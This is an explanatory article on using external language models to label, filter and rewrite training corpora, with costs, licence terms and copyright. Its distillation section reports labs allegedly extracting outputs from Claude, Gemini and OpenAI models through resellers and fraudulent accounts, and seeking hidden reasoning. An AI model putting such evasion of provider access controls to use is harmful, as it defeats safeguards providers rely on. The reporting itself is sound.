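# Using Commercial Language Models to Clean and Rewrite Training Data: Methods and Risks

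## What it means to clean training data with another company's model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write from existing text. Its developers collect a very large body of text, called the corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next token well. Tokens are short strings of characters, on average about three quarters of an English word. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, one long run over the corpus. Arcee AI pretrained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is far shorter. It uses chosen examples, often an instruction paired with a good answer, to teach the model to do what a user asks.

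Much of a pretraining corpus comes from the public web, and web text is messy. Developers have always cleaned it, and many now do so by asking an existing language model to score, rewrite or translate documents. The existing model is the external model, and the one later trained on the cleaned data is the successor model. Some external models are commercial services that charge per call. Others are open-weight, meaning that their makers have published the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Text that a model writes for training counts as synthetic data, even if it started from a real document.

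### One page, three operations

Suppose a web crawler has fetched this page from a small (invented) harbour museum in Scotland:

```
Home
Visit
Collections
Shop
Contact
Log in
Save 20% on garden furniture this weekend!
Open Tue to Sun, 10 to 5
Herring merchants founded the museum in 1911 in the old customs house.
The auld boats aye needed tar afore the first o May.
```

A developer can have the external model label the text, then use ordinary software to keep or delete it without changing the wording of what remains. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to mark each line of web pages as clean or name what was wrong with it. The final categories include navigation, promotion and contact information. This method would remove the museum's menu and the text about garden furniture. It might also remove the opening hours as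 contact information, even though a visitor would find them the most useful line on the page. It would keep the founding date. The sentence in Scots could be kept or removed, since another category covers "Formatting, Style & Errors".

Rewriting replaces the museum's words. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, asked a model to paraphrase each passage in the kind of English found on Wikipedia. For the museum, the result could read:

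Herring merchants founded the museum in 1911 in the old customs house. It opens from Tuesday to Sunday, 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. Fishermen traditionally tarred their boats before 1 May.

The rewritten version is much better prose for a model to learn from, and it puts the hours in a sentence. But it drops the Scots and adds that fishermen did the tarring, when there is nothing on the original page about who did it. The guess is plausible, and the successor model would train on it as if the museum had written it. Faithfulness is the usual term for how far a rewritten text keeps the content of its source without adding to it.

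In back-translation, the external model leaves the text unchanged and writes an input to pair with it. It might translate the founding sentence into German. The developer can then train a successor model to translate from German, using the machine-made German as the input and the museum's own English as the output. Or the external model might write a question that the sentence answers, such as "Who started the harbour museum, and when?", which gives a fine-tuning example with a human-written answer. This method can preserve even the Scots, because the successor model learns to produce the original text.

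### Why rules and human readers fell short

The older way to clean a page is to apply a list of fixed rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used for C4, a web corpus from 2019 that many later models used. One rule deletes every line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words. On the museum page, this correctly removes the menu, but it also removes the opening hours, which have no full stop, and keeps the furniture sale, which ends in an exclamation mark. Another rule discards any page with fewer than five sentences, so it removes the whole museum page, which has only three.

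Later rules are more careful but still crude. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, drops the punctuation rule because it deleted too much text. One of the replacements, listed in *GneissWeb* (2025), discards a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Seven of the ten lines on the museum's page are that short, so the rule discards the page unless the program that extracted the text from the page's code had already removed the menu. If the menu was removed, the whole page stays, including the text about garden furniture.

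Both kinds of error show up at scale. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that a conventional set of filters removed about 18% of the high-quality tokens in its web data. Quality was judged by a small model trained on a language model's scores, so the figure measures how far the filters disagree with the model and assumes the model is right. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Filters also leave clutter behind. Henriksson and colleagues classed 14% of some 328,000 lines as low quality in a sample of FineWeb that had already passed all of FineWeb's rules.

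People would catch most of this, but there is far too much text for them to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 375,000 working years to read FineWeb once. Relying on human writers also limits fine-tuning. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Self-Instruct* that human-written instructions are expensive and mostly cover a few familiar kinds of task.

The scarcity of good text gave developers a reason to rewrite it as well as filter it. Strict filtering by models works well on benchmarks, but Su and colleagues point out that it removed around 90% of the original web text from two leading corpora. One of them, FineWeb-Edu, keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A training run as long as Trinity Large's would have to repeat those tokens about thirteen times, and repetition brings diminishing returns after roughly four passes. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues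 (2026) note in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that the computing power available for training has grown much faster than the supply of good natural text. Rewriting can salvage pages that a filter would reject and turn one good page into several different ones.

### From 175 tasks to trillions of tokens

The practice spread quickly in fine-tuning. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a list of eight instructions, six written by people and two that it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list. Software discarded new instructions that overlapped too heavily with old ones, and GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the rest. This produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that only 54% were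 valid in every part. Yet fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained with private user data and human labels.

In that work, GPT-3 learned from its own output. Three months later, a Stanford group trained one model on the output of another. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples from a newer model, text-davinci-003, and fine-tuned Meta's much smaller LLaMA on them in three hours. In a blind comparison, the fine-tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Five student authors were the judges, so the test was not very rigorous, but it showed that a model could be trained to answer much like a commercial one for little money. The group allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output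 to build competing models.

The practice then spread to pretraining, where researchers first had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write children's stories and textbook passages for small models. That was expensive at scale, and in January 2024 Maini and colleagues proposed rewriting web pages instead, a method they called WRAP. By the end of that year, Su and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia had produced over 1.8 trillion tokens in a similar way. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, named Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported substantial use of rewriting or real gains from it. DatologyAI sells this kind of work, so it had an incentive to find the approach popular, but later evidence supports its account.

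The same company generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) released 486 billion rewritten tokens for anyone to use. Smaller projects also rewrite their data. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model small enough for a phone, describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of weaker web text into 73 billion, and treats this as standard practice. In October 2026, Roberts and colleagues called rewrites "a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora".

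### Judging, rewriting and writing afresh

How much of the external model ends up in the corpus depends on what it had permission to do.

A model that only judges texts can't add words to them, but its choices still shape the training data. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that filtering for educational value favoured history and science and pushed out entertainment, business and travel. A judge could keep the museum page out of the successor model's training data, but it could not add the fishermen to the page. A model that only picks lines to delete can't add anything either, so every remaining word is still the museum's. *DataOrchestra* (2026) lists this kind of deletion separately from rewriting.

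A model that rewrites a page supplies the wording, style, emphasis and occasional invented detail, but the facts are supposed to come from the page. Su and colleagues stress that their method does not treat the model as a "knowledge bank", and Maini and colleagues make the same argument, which is why both could use fairly small models. A model that writes from scratch has no such source. If asked for an encyclopedia entry about a harbour museum, it must take the merchants, the date and the customs house from what it learned in training, or make them up. DatologyAI calls this approach "generator-driven", in contrast to "source rephrasing", and warns that the output takes on the generator's gaps and biases along with its knowledge. There is also no original text to check the output against.

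The line between rewriting and writing new text is blurry. One of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested tells the model to turn a document into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Applied to the museum example, it might produce a question about the building's age in 1961, though neither the question nor the arithmetic is on the page. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data for a Japanese model that was made by having an external model reword existing questions and write new answers to them. Rewording the questions is rewriting, but the new answers draw at least partly on the external model's own knowledge.

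There is some evidence that even ordinary rewriting passes knowledge from the rewriting model to the model trained on its output. Roberts and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text in the training mix and found that for mathematics and code their fitted optimum eventually reached 100%. They attribute this to the rewriting model having trained on better mathematical and programming material than the web corpus contained, so that the successor model picked up those skills through it. The format probably explains part of the gain in mathematics, since one of the four rewriting styles was a mathematical exposition, but it's harder to see how format alone would do the same for code. The "knowledge bank" claim is therefore best read as a description of the prompt's instructions, which don't guarantee what the model contributes.

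Back-translation does not fit neatly into this scheme. The external model writes one half of each pair, either from scratch or by translation, but the successor model usually learns to produce the other half, which a person wrote.

### Who does the bulk of the work

ChatGPT and its rivals made the practice famous, but pretraining projects now often use open-weight models for most of the work, mainly because they are cheaper. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper commercial models, would cost about $46 million. Its developers instead labelled a sample and trained classifiers on the labels. Su and colleagues rewrote text with Mistral NeMo, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the German phone model relied on the open-weight Qwen3-8B.

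Researchers tend to use commercial models at the start, on a sample of the data. Henriksson and colleagues paid for labels on 20,000 documents, then trained a small classifier to label a corpus of 15 million. Idahl and colleagues had several leading models annotate a training sample, trained a small open-weight model to imitate them, and ran that model over three billion documents. They labelled a few documents by hand because the commercial services' content filters sometimes blocked unpleasant material.

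A commercial model can also supply examples for training a cheaper model to do the cleaning. PDF files record where each character sits on the page but little about reading order, which makes it hard to extract clean text. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model for this task on GPT-4o's transcriptions of about 260,000 pages. The fine-tuned model converts a million pages for about $190, compared with $6,240 for GPT-4o at its discounted rate. Its text later made up about 5% of one 100-billion-token training mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the same institute.

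The other common use of a commercial model is to check other models' output. Maini and colleagues refined their rewriting prompt by comparing the output of mid-sized models with GPT-4's. Idahl and colleagues graded their small annotator by its agreement with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents, a method that counts Gemini's mistakes as correct answers.

An open-weight model may still come from a commercial laboratory. The one that reworked the Japanese questions and answers was gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI.

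## Choosing the model: cost, terms of use and copyright

OpenAI offers both commercial models and an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which developers can run on their own or rented machines. OpenAI forbids customers of its commercial models from training a competing model on the output, but the licence for gpt-oss-120b has no such rule. A developer who picks the wrong model may have to throw the output away and pay to generate it again, so it is best to check the terms before generating any text.

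### The price of ten million documents

Commercial providers bill input and output separately, and output costs several times more. Suppose a developer has 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each and wants a model to rewrite every one at about the same length. That makes 10 billion tokens in and 10 billion out. OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, the model that Henriksson and colleagues used to label web pages, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices the job costs:

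(10,000 × $0.15) + (10,000 × $0.60) = $1,500 + $6,000 = $7,500

The table below uses launch prices for two small commercial models and assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, rents for $3 an hour. Providers change their prices often, so the same calculation for a real job needs current prices.

| Option | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 in, $0.60 out per million tokens | $7,500 |
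| GPT-4o mini, overnight batch | half price | $3,750 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | $1 in, $5 out per million tokens | $60,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, overnight batch | half price | $30,000 |
| Rented H100, small open-weight model | 5,000 tokens written per second | about $1,700 |
| Rented H100, small open-weight model | 2,000 tokens written per second | about $4,200 |

With rented hardware, the cost depends on speed. At 5,000 tokens a second, one chip would finish the job in about 556 hours, and eight chips would finish it in about three days. That speed is an assumption, and actual speed varies with the size of the model and the skill of whoever sets it up. Below about 2,200 tokens a second, GPT-4o mini's batch service is cheaper than renting.

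The developer pays for the instructions again with every document, so a 250-token prompt adds $375 to the GPT-4o mini job. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill this as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per document would add another $6,000. Labelling costs much less than rewriting because the model writes so little. With ten tokens of output per document, labelling the same 10 million documents would cost about $1,560.

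For a job of this size, price shouldn't decide the choice. Renting chips saves at most a few thousand dollars compared with GPT-4o mini, and an engineer who spends two weeks getting the hardware to run well could use up that saving. Price matters more for pretraining. Rephrasing on the scale of Trinity Large, 6.5 trillion tokens of output, would cost about $2.4 million through GPT-4o mini's batch service, $19.5 million through Haiku's, and $1.1 million on rented chips at the faster speed. Small models rewrite well enough that large projects have little reason to pay for a commercial one.

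### Privacy and repeatability

Some of the text that developers want to clean is confidential, such as medical notes or customer emails. The commercial providers promise not to train on what paying customers send. OpenAI promises this in its services agreement unless the customer explicitly agrees otherwise. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar promise, though a customer can waive it by switching on a setting described in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. But Google may use what people send to its free service to improve its products, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary by a company that tracks such documents. Even testing a cleaning prompt on real patient notes through the free service could therefore allow Google to use those notes.

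A provider that promises not to train on a customer's text may still look at it. OpenAI still allows itself to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It also bars customers from submitting health information covered by US privacy law unless they have signed a separate addendum. A developer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send the text to anyone. If the machines are rented, the text reaches the company that owns them, but no model provider sees it.

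Open-weight models have a clearer advantage when someone wants to repeat the work. Taori and colleagues made the Alpaca data with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024, so nobody can now run their prompts through the same model. OpenAI's agreement lets it update its services periodically. Customers may end the contract if an update materially reduces what a service can do, but the agreement gives them no right to keep using the old version. Anthropic can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, which could leave a long job unfinished. Developers can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely. Small differences in hardware and software can still change individual words in its output, so the output is worth saving too.

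### What the commercial terms forbid

OpenAI bars customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". This quotation is from the full agreement of May 2025. The business terms are now dated 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* recorded no change to them up to 21 October. OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, repeats the clause word for word.

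In the agreement, "output" means whatever the service returns in response to the customer's input. This includes rewritten pages, translations and invented instructions, as well as labels such as "promotion" and quality scores such as 4 out of 5. OpenAI does not define competing, so what counts as competing is much less clear. A general chatbot plainly competes with ChatGPT, but a model that answers visitors' questions inside one museum probably doesn't. If the museum trained a translation model and sold it to other museums, OpenAI could argue that the model competes with ChatGPT, because people also pay for ChatGPT to translate.

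OpenAI makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially. A quality classifier fits that description well, so a company can have GPT-4o mini label a sample, train a classifier on the labels and use it in-house. If the company publishes the classifier, as open research projects often do, it loses the exception and has to argue that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI.

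It is harder to say whether OpenAI's terms allow a developer to use the classifier to choose training data for another model. That model's corpus may contain only original text and no OpenAI output. On a narrow reading, the developer used the output only to build the classifier, which OpenAI allows. On a broad reading, the developer also used the output to develop the second model, because the labels determined which texts it was trained on. The wording supports either reading. The narrow one seems more natural, since the exception is meant for organising data, but a company building a rival to ChatGPT would take a real risk by relying on it.

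Anthropic's terms, as of November 2026, are stricter. A customer may not use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's approval. The rule covers any use of Claude for that purpose, whatever form the output takes, and has no exception for classifiers. Labelling a corpus for a rival chatbot therefore looks forbidden, even if people wrote every word of it. The terms also forbid helping someone else to do this.

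Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar restriction. The April 2025 copy bars developers from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services", and ConductAtlas still lists a ban on developing competing models in its 2026 summary. Like Anthropic's rule, this one applies to use of the service, so it appears to cover labels as well as rewritten text when the successor model is a competitor. A small classifier that only sorts documents is hard to see as a competitor to Gemini, but that makes little difference if it was built to sort training data for a model that does compete.

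OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers that they own the output, but these restrictions are promises in a contract, so a customer can own a rewritten page and still have agreed not to train certain models on it. Someone who downloads a published dataset of such pages does not usually make any promise to the provider by doing so, but the publisher has made one and may have broken it.

Breaking OpenAI's ban on competing models could be expensive. The agreement normally limits what either side can owe the other to a year's fees and rules out claims for lost profits, but OpenAI can claim lost profits if the customer breaches the section containing the ban. The cap still applies unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a deliberate breach might count as wilful misconduct.

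### Open-weight licences

Many open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Mistral NeMo, are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The licence covers copying, changing and distributing the model itself. It does not restrict how people use text the model writes, so a developer may use the model's labels and rewrites, and classifiers trained on them, to build a directly competing model.

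Some open models carry more restrictions, as Meta's Llama licences show. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' output to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a requirement that developers who train a model on Llama's output and distribute it begin the model's name with "Llama". The rule covers output used "to create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model, which is broad enough to raise the same doubt about labels and classifiers as OpenAI's clause. The rule only imposes an awkward name, but a company that used Llama to rewrite a small part of its corpus might not expect it to apply.

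### The distillation dispute of 2026

These clauses got little public attention until 2026, when American companies accused Chinese rivals of breaking them on a large scale through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the other's abilities. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic had barred commercial access from China, and it wrote that the laboratories got around the ban through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The main targets were coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

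The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google made a similar complaint that month about a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, which it called intellectual property theft. In April, a White House memo quoted by ASIS International alleged a deliberate campaign using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation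 Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported activity going back to the first week of July. The operators sought the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce while working on a problem. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users because it could help others reproduce the models' abilities. The company linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

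Large-scale covert use is quite believable, even though Anthropic both made the complaint and counted the exchanges. Anthropic explained that it identified the laboratories by matching technical records to their infrastructure and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence is weaker for how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic asserts that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges can't show that.

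Anthropic defends its restrictions on both safety and commercial grounds. Its models refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and a model trained on their outputs could learn the abilities without the refusals. Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens US limits on chip exports to China, because it lets laboratories there copy abilities they lack the computing power to develop. The commercial argument is that a rival can acquire in months, for little money, what took years and a great deal of money to build.

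Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, takes the opposite view. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) collects Tan's remarks to CNBC and TechCrunch. Asked what to do about distillation, Tan said "I would do nothing", and suggested that smaller American laboratories should be free to distil frontier models too. Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers may do with answers they have paid for, and notes that those companies never asked permission to train on everyone else's writing. Tan's worst fear is a single dominant provider, and cheap open-weight models are a defence against that. Y Combinator funds many startups that would benefit from such models, but the complaint about permission is still hard to dismiss. It doesn't excuse fake accounts, and Tan doesn't claim that it does. Tan proposes that laboratories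 distil openly, as ordinary customers.

Ordinary data cleaning can look like an attack to the provider. Anthropic lists the signs of an attack as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. A job that rewrites 10 million documents sends the same instructions 10 million times, three times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, and every exchange produces training data. Unlike the campaigns that Anthropic described, which hid who was asking and tried to copy the model's own skills, an honest customer uses its real name, stays within the permitted regions and sends its own documents.

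Being open about using a model to rewrite training data doesn't make it permissible. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. A startup that openly used OpenAI's models to rewrite web pages for training a competing chatbot would meet that definition. Roberts and colleagues also found signs that rewriting passes on some of the rewriting model's knowledge, so the content of the output doesn't cleanly separate rewriting from distillation.

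The defences may also harm honest customers. Toner (2026) told US senators in April that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups. It is also developing ways to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation, and intends them not to affect legitimate customers. The US agencies recommend that providers change their responses when they suspect malicious distillation. If a provider wrongly suspected a cleaning job, it could return worse text without telling the customer, who might not notice until after training.

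### Whether rewriting removes copyright

Tan's complaint about permission applies to data cleaners too, since most of the pages they rewrite belong to somebody. One meaning of "data laundering" is passing protected text through a model so that the output appears to have no owner. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to guarantee that they have the rights to submit their input, which few developers could honestly do for 10 million pages from the open web. OpenAI promises to protect enterprise customers against copyright claims over output, but under its *Service Terms* it doesn't do so if the customer had no right to use the input. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's input and requires the customer to defend Anthropic against them. Developers who run an open-weight model avoid making these promises, but the page's owner can still sue them.

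US copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Anyone may repeat the fact, from the invented museum page, that herring merchants founded the museum in 1911. A rewrite that keeps only such facts in new sentences probably contains nothing the museum could claim. In a short story, however, copyright can also protect the characters and the detailed course of the plot, and a faithful paraphrase keeps both. The copyright owner also controls adaptations, so changing every word may not be enough to avoid infringement. Rewriting is therefore most effective at removing protected material from encyclopedic text and least effective for fiction.

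The developer also copies the original page before the external model rewrites it. Under US law, the developer needs permission or a defence for that copy, and the usual defence is fair use. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the closest case so far because it concerned reworded training data. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused it a licence. Ross then bought about 25,000 sets of questions and answers from a contractor, whose lawyers had written them using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ones whose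 wording closely matched a question in Ross's data but not the judgment itself. He rejected fair use, mainly because Ross was building a competitor.

If that reasoning holds, rewriting the source before training on it is no defence when the new text stays close to the original. But in that case people did the rewriting, the product competed directly with the source, and Bibas noted that Ross's system was not generative AI. In June 2025 the Third Circuit court of appeals agreed to review whether the headnotes were original enough to protect and whether Ross's use was fair. Anyone relying on the ruling needs to check the outcome of that appeal. Two federal judges in California reached a different result in June 2025, each finding that training a language model on books was fair use on the facts of the case.

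The US Copyright Office took a position between these in its report on AI training, released in May 2025. It expects some training to be fair use and some not. Research that doesn't compete with the originals has a good chance of qualifying, but commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce competing material, especially works obtained illegally, goes beyond what courts have accepted. The report doesn't bind any court. In it, the Office treats collecting the texts and training on them as separate acts of copying that each need justifying. On that view, a clean rewrite can help justify the later copies but can't undo the copying done to collect the original texts.

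The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of what a model produces. A rewritten page may therefore have no copyright of its own, but it still carries whatever remains of the original author's copyright. OpenAI assigns its customers its rights in output, "if any", and it may have none in a rewritten page. The original owner is also harder to find once the wording has changed, unless the developer has kept a record linking the new text to its source.

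## Filtering a corpus by a model's judgements

Filtering avoids the question of who owns a rewritten page, because it doesn't change the wording of the pages it keeps. In most projects, the external model labels only a sample, and a small quality classifier trained on those labels scores the rest.

The developer usually starts with a rubric, the written instructions for judging a text. The external model applies the rubric to a sample, people label a few of the same texts, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. If they agree well enough, the developer trains a classifier on the model's labels, runs it over the whole corpus and discards every text that scores below a chosen threshold. Finally, the developer trains some small models on the filtered text and others on the unfiltered text, and compares their results on standard tests.

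A rubric can be short. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) had a model rate, from 1 to 5, the formatting of each answer in *FineVision*, a collection of images paired with questions and answers. A 5 was for text that was "Clean, professional, proper grammar/punctuation, well-structured", and a 1 was for garbled text. The model had to reply with the number alone. The rubric leaves it to the model to judge what counts as professional and whether dialect is bad grammar.

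The human labels can also help a developer choose the external model. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes using 100 texts to pick the best combination of model, prompt and prompt language. The researchers labelled 50 Romanian texts by hand. The other 50 were translated from English pages and kept the scores an existing English classifier had given the originals, so half of the test measured agreement with that classifier.

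### FinerWeb-10BT from labels to classifier

Henriksson and colleagues published numbers for almost every step of making FinerWeb-10BT, their filtered sample of FineWeb. GPT-4o mini processed the 20,000 sample documents up to 15 consecutive lines at a time. If a line wasn't clean, the model could label it with a fault from a list or add a new fault to the list. The researchers shuffled the list after each round so that its order would not bias the choice. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines and produced 547 fault names.

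GPT-4o mini used 142 of the fault names only once, often for lines that looked fine, so the researchers relabelled lines with rare names as clean and checked samples of the rest by hand. This left 382 names and reduced the share of lines labelled bad from about 16% to 14%. OpenAI's o1-preview then sorted the names into eight kinds of fault, and the researchers corrected the cases where it had missed a name or placed one twice.

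The labels also reflect the researchers' preference for continuous prose written by people. Programming code counted as a fault, so the same filter would ruin a corpus for a coding model. Some labels reflect quirks of GPT-4o mini, such as marking "shut up" as toxic.

Two people then checked the labels on 50 documents, 726 lines in all. Their agreement with GPT-4o mini averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

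κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters here because most lines are clean. Two judges who each marked 86% of lines as clean at random would agree on about 76% of all lines. When the researchers reduced the labels to clean or not clean, average kappa was 0.73. If the people and the model each marked about 86% of lines as clean, they agreed on roughly 94% of lines.

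This is good agreement, but the two people saw GPT-4o mini's label and said whether they accepted it, which probably made them agree more often than if they had chosen labels without seeing the model's. Their separate scores for the full set of labels were 0.79 and 0.60, so they must have disagreed with each other fairly often. Some of the disagreement with the model may have arisen because the categories are vague.

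Henriksson and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model suited to classification, on 70% of the labelled lines and tested it on another 20%. The classifier found 91% of the test lines that GPT-4o mini had labelled clean (recall), and 88% of the lines it called clean had that label (precision).

### How many good lines the filter loses

A recall of 0.91 means that the classifier misjudges 90 of every 1,000 good lines. About 862 of every 1,000 lines in the sample are good, so it would misjudge about 78 of those 862.

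The number of bad lines the classifier catches is harder to work out, because the test set may have contained more bad text than the corpus does, perhaps about a third. If the two had the same share, then in 1,000 lines the classifier would correctly pass 784 of the 862 good ones and, at a precision of 0.88, wrongly pass about 107 of the 138 bad ones. It would catch only 31 bad lines, and most of the lines it rejected would be good. That doesn't fit its other published scores. It put 81% of the test lines in the right category and averaged 0.66 on a measure that gives all nine categories equal weight, which it couldn't have done if it missed most of the bad lines. If a third of the test set was bad, the classifier would catch around 104 of the 138 bad lines and still lose the other 78 good ones. In the confusion matrix, a grid that compares the two sets of labels, most of the mistakes are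 lines wrongly labelled clean, which Henriksson and colleagues considered the safer error.

The final filter instead ignored the eight kinds of fault and used only the classifier's estimate of the probability that a line was clean. Of the two thresholds tried, 0.50 removed 8% of lines and 0.90 removed 25%. In every 1,000 lines, about 138 are bad. The stricter threshold deletes 250, so it deletes at least 112 good lines, or about one in eight of all good lines. The looser threshold deletes only 80, so it leaves at least 58 bad lines. These counts of good and bad lines assume that GPT-4o mini's labels are correct.

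The researchers trained GPT-2, a small and old model design, on the original text and on both filtered versions. They repeated each run five times and tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Models trained on either filtered version reached the unfiltered models' best score in about 6,000 fewer steps, a 32% reduction. The stricter filter did slightly better than the looser one, even though it discarded many good lines.

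The benefit looks real but small. The filtered models finished at about 0.31 on HellaSwag, where guessing would score 0.25. The paper reports a gain of 0.1 points over unfiltered text, which can't be on the same scale because the unfiltered models would then have scored below guessing. The researchers left a comparison with deleting lines at random for later work. HellaSwag also consists of everyday prose, the kind of text that the filter was built to keep.

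### Other ways to define quality

Most filters judge whole documents, following several designs from 2023 and 2024. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met more criteria. The classifier trained on these scores has about 110 million parameters and can read only 512 tokens, around 380 words, at a time. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3.

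A model may not apply a scale like this consistently, and it is often easier to say which of two texts is better. QuRating had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on qualities such as style and educational value. Its developers then fitted a score, s, to each text so that the scores predicted the choices:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text two points ahead wins about 88% of the time. The scores don't show whether either text is good enough to keep, so the developer still has to choose a threshold. *CritiQ* (2025) describes a later form of pairwise comparison in which people first choose the better text in about 30 pairs, and a group of models then works out criteria that explain their choices. For code, mathematics and logic, the method improved agreement with human preferences on separate test pairs.

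Instruction-tuning datasets are small enough for a commercial model to score every example. AlpaGasus (2023) used ChatGPT to score the 52,000 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. A model fine-tuned on those examples beat the original Alpaca in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The result suggested that most of the examples were unnecessary, but OpenAI made both the filter and the main judge.

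DCLM's developers trained a classifier to tell examples of good text apart from ordinary web pages, rather than using a rubric, to filter this 2024 web corpus. The classifier used fastText, a method that takes very little compute and relies mostly on which words and short phrases appear. According to *GneissWeb*, the good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. GPT-4's writing therefore partly determined what counted as good text, although GPT-4 didn't judge any web pages.

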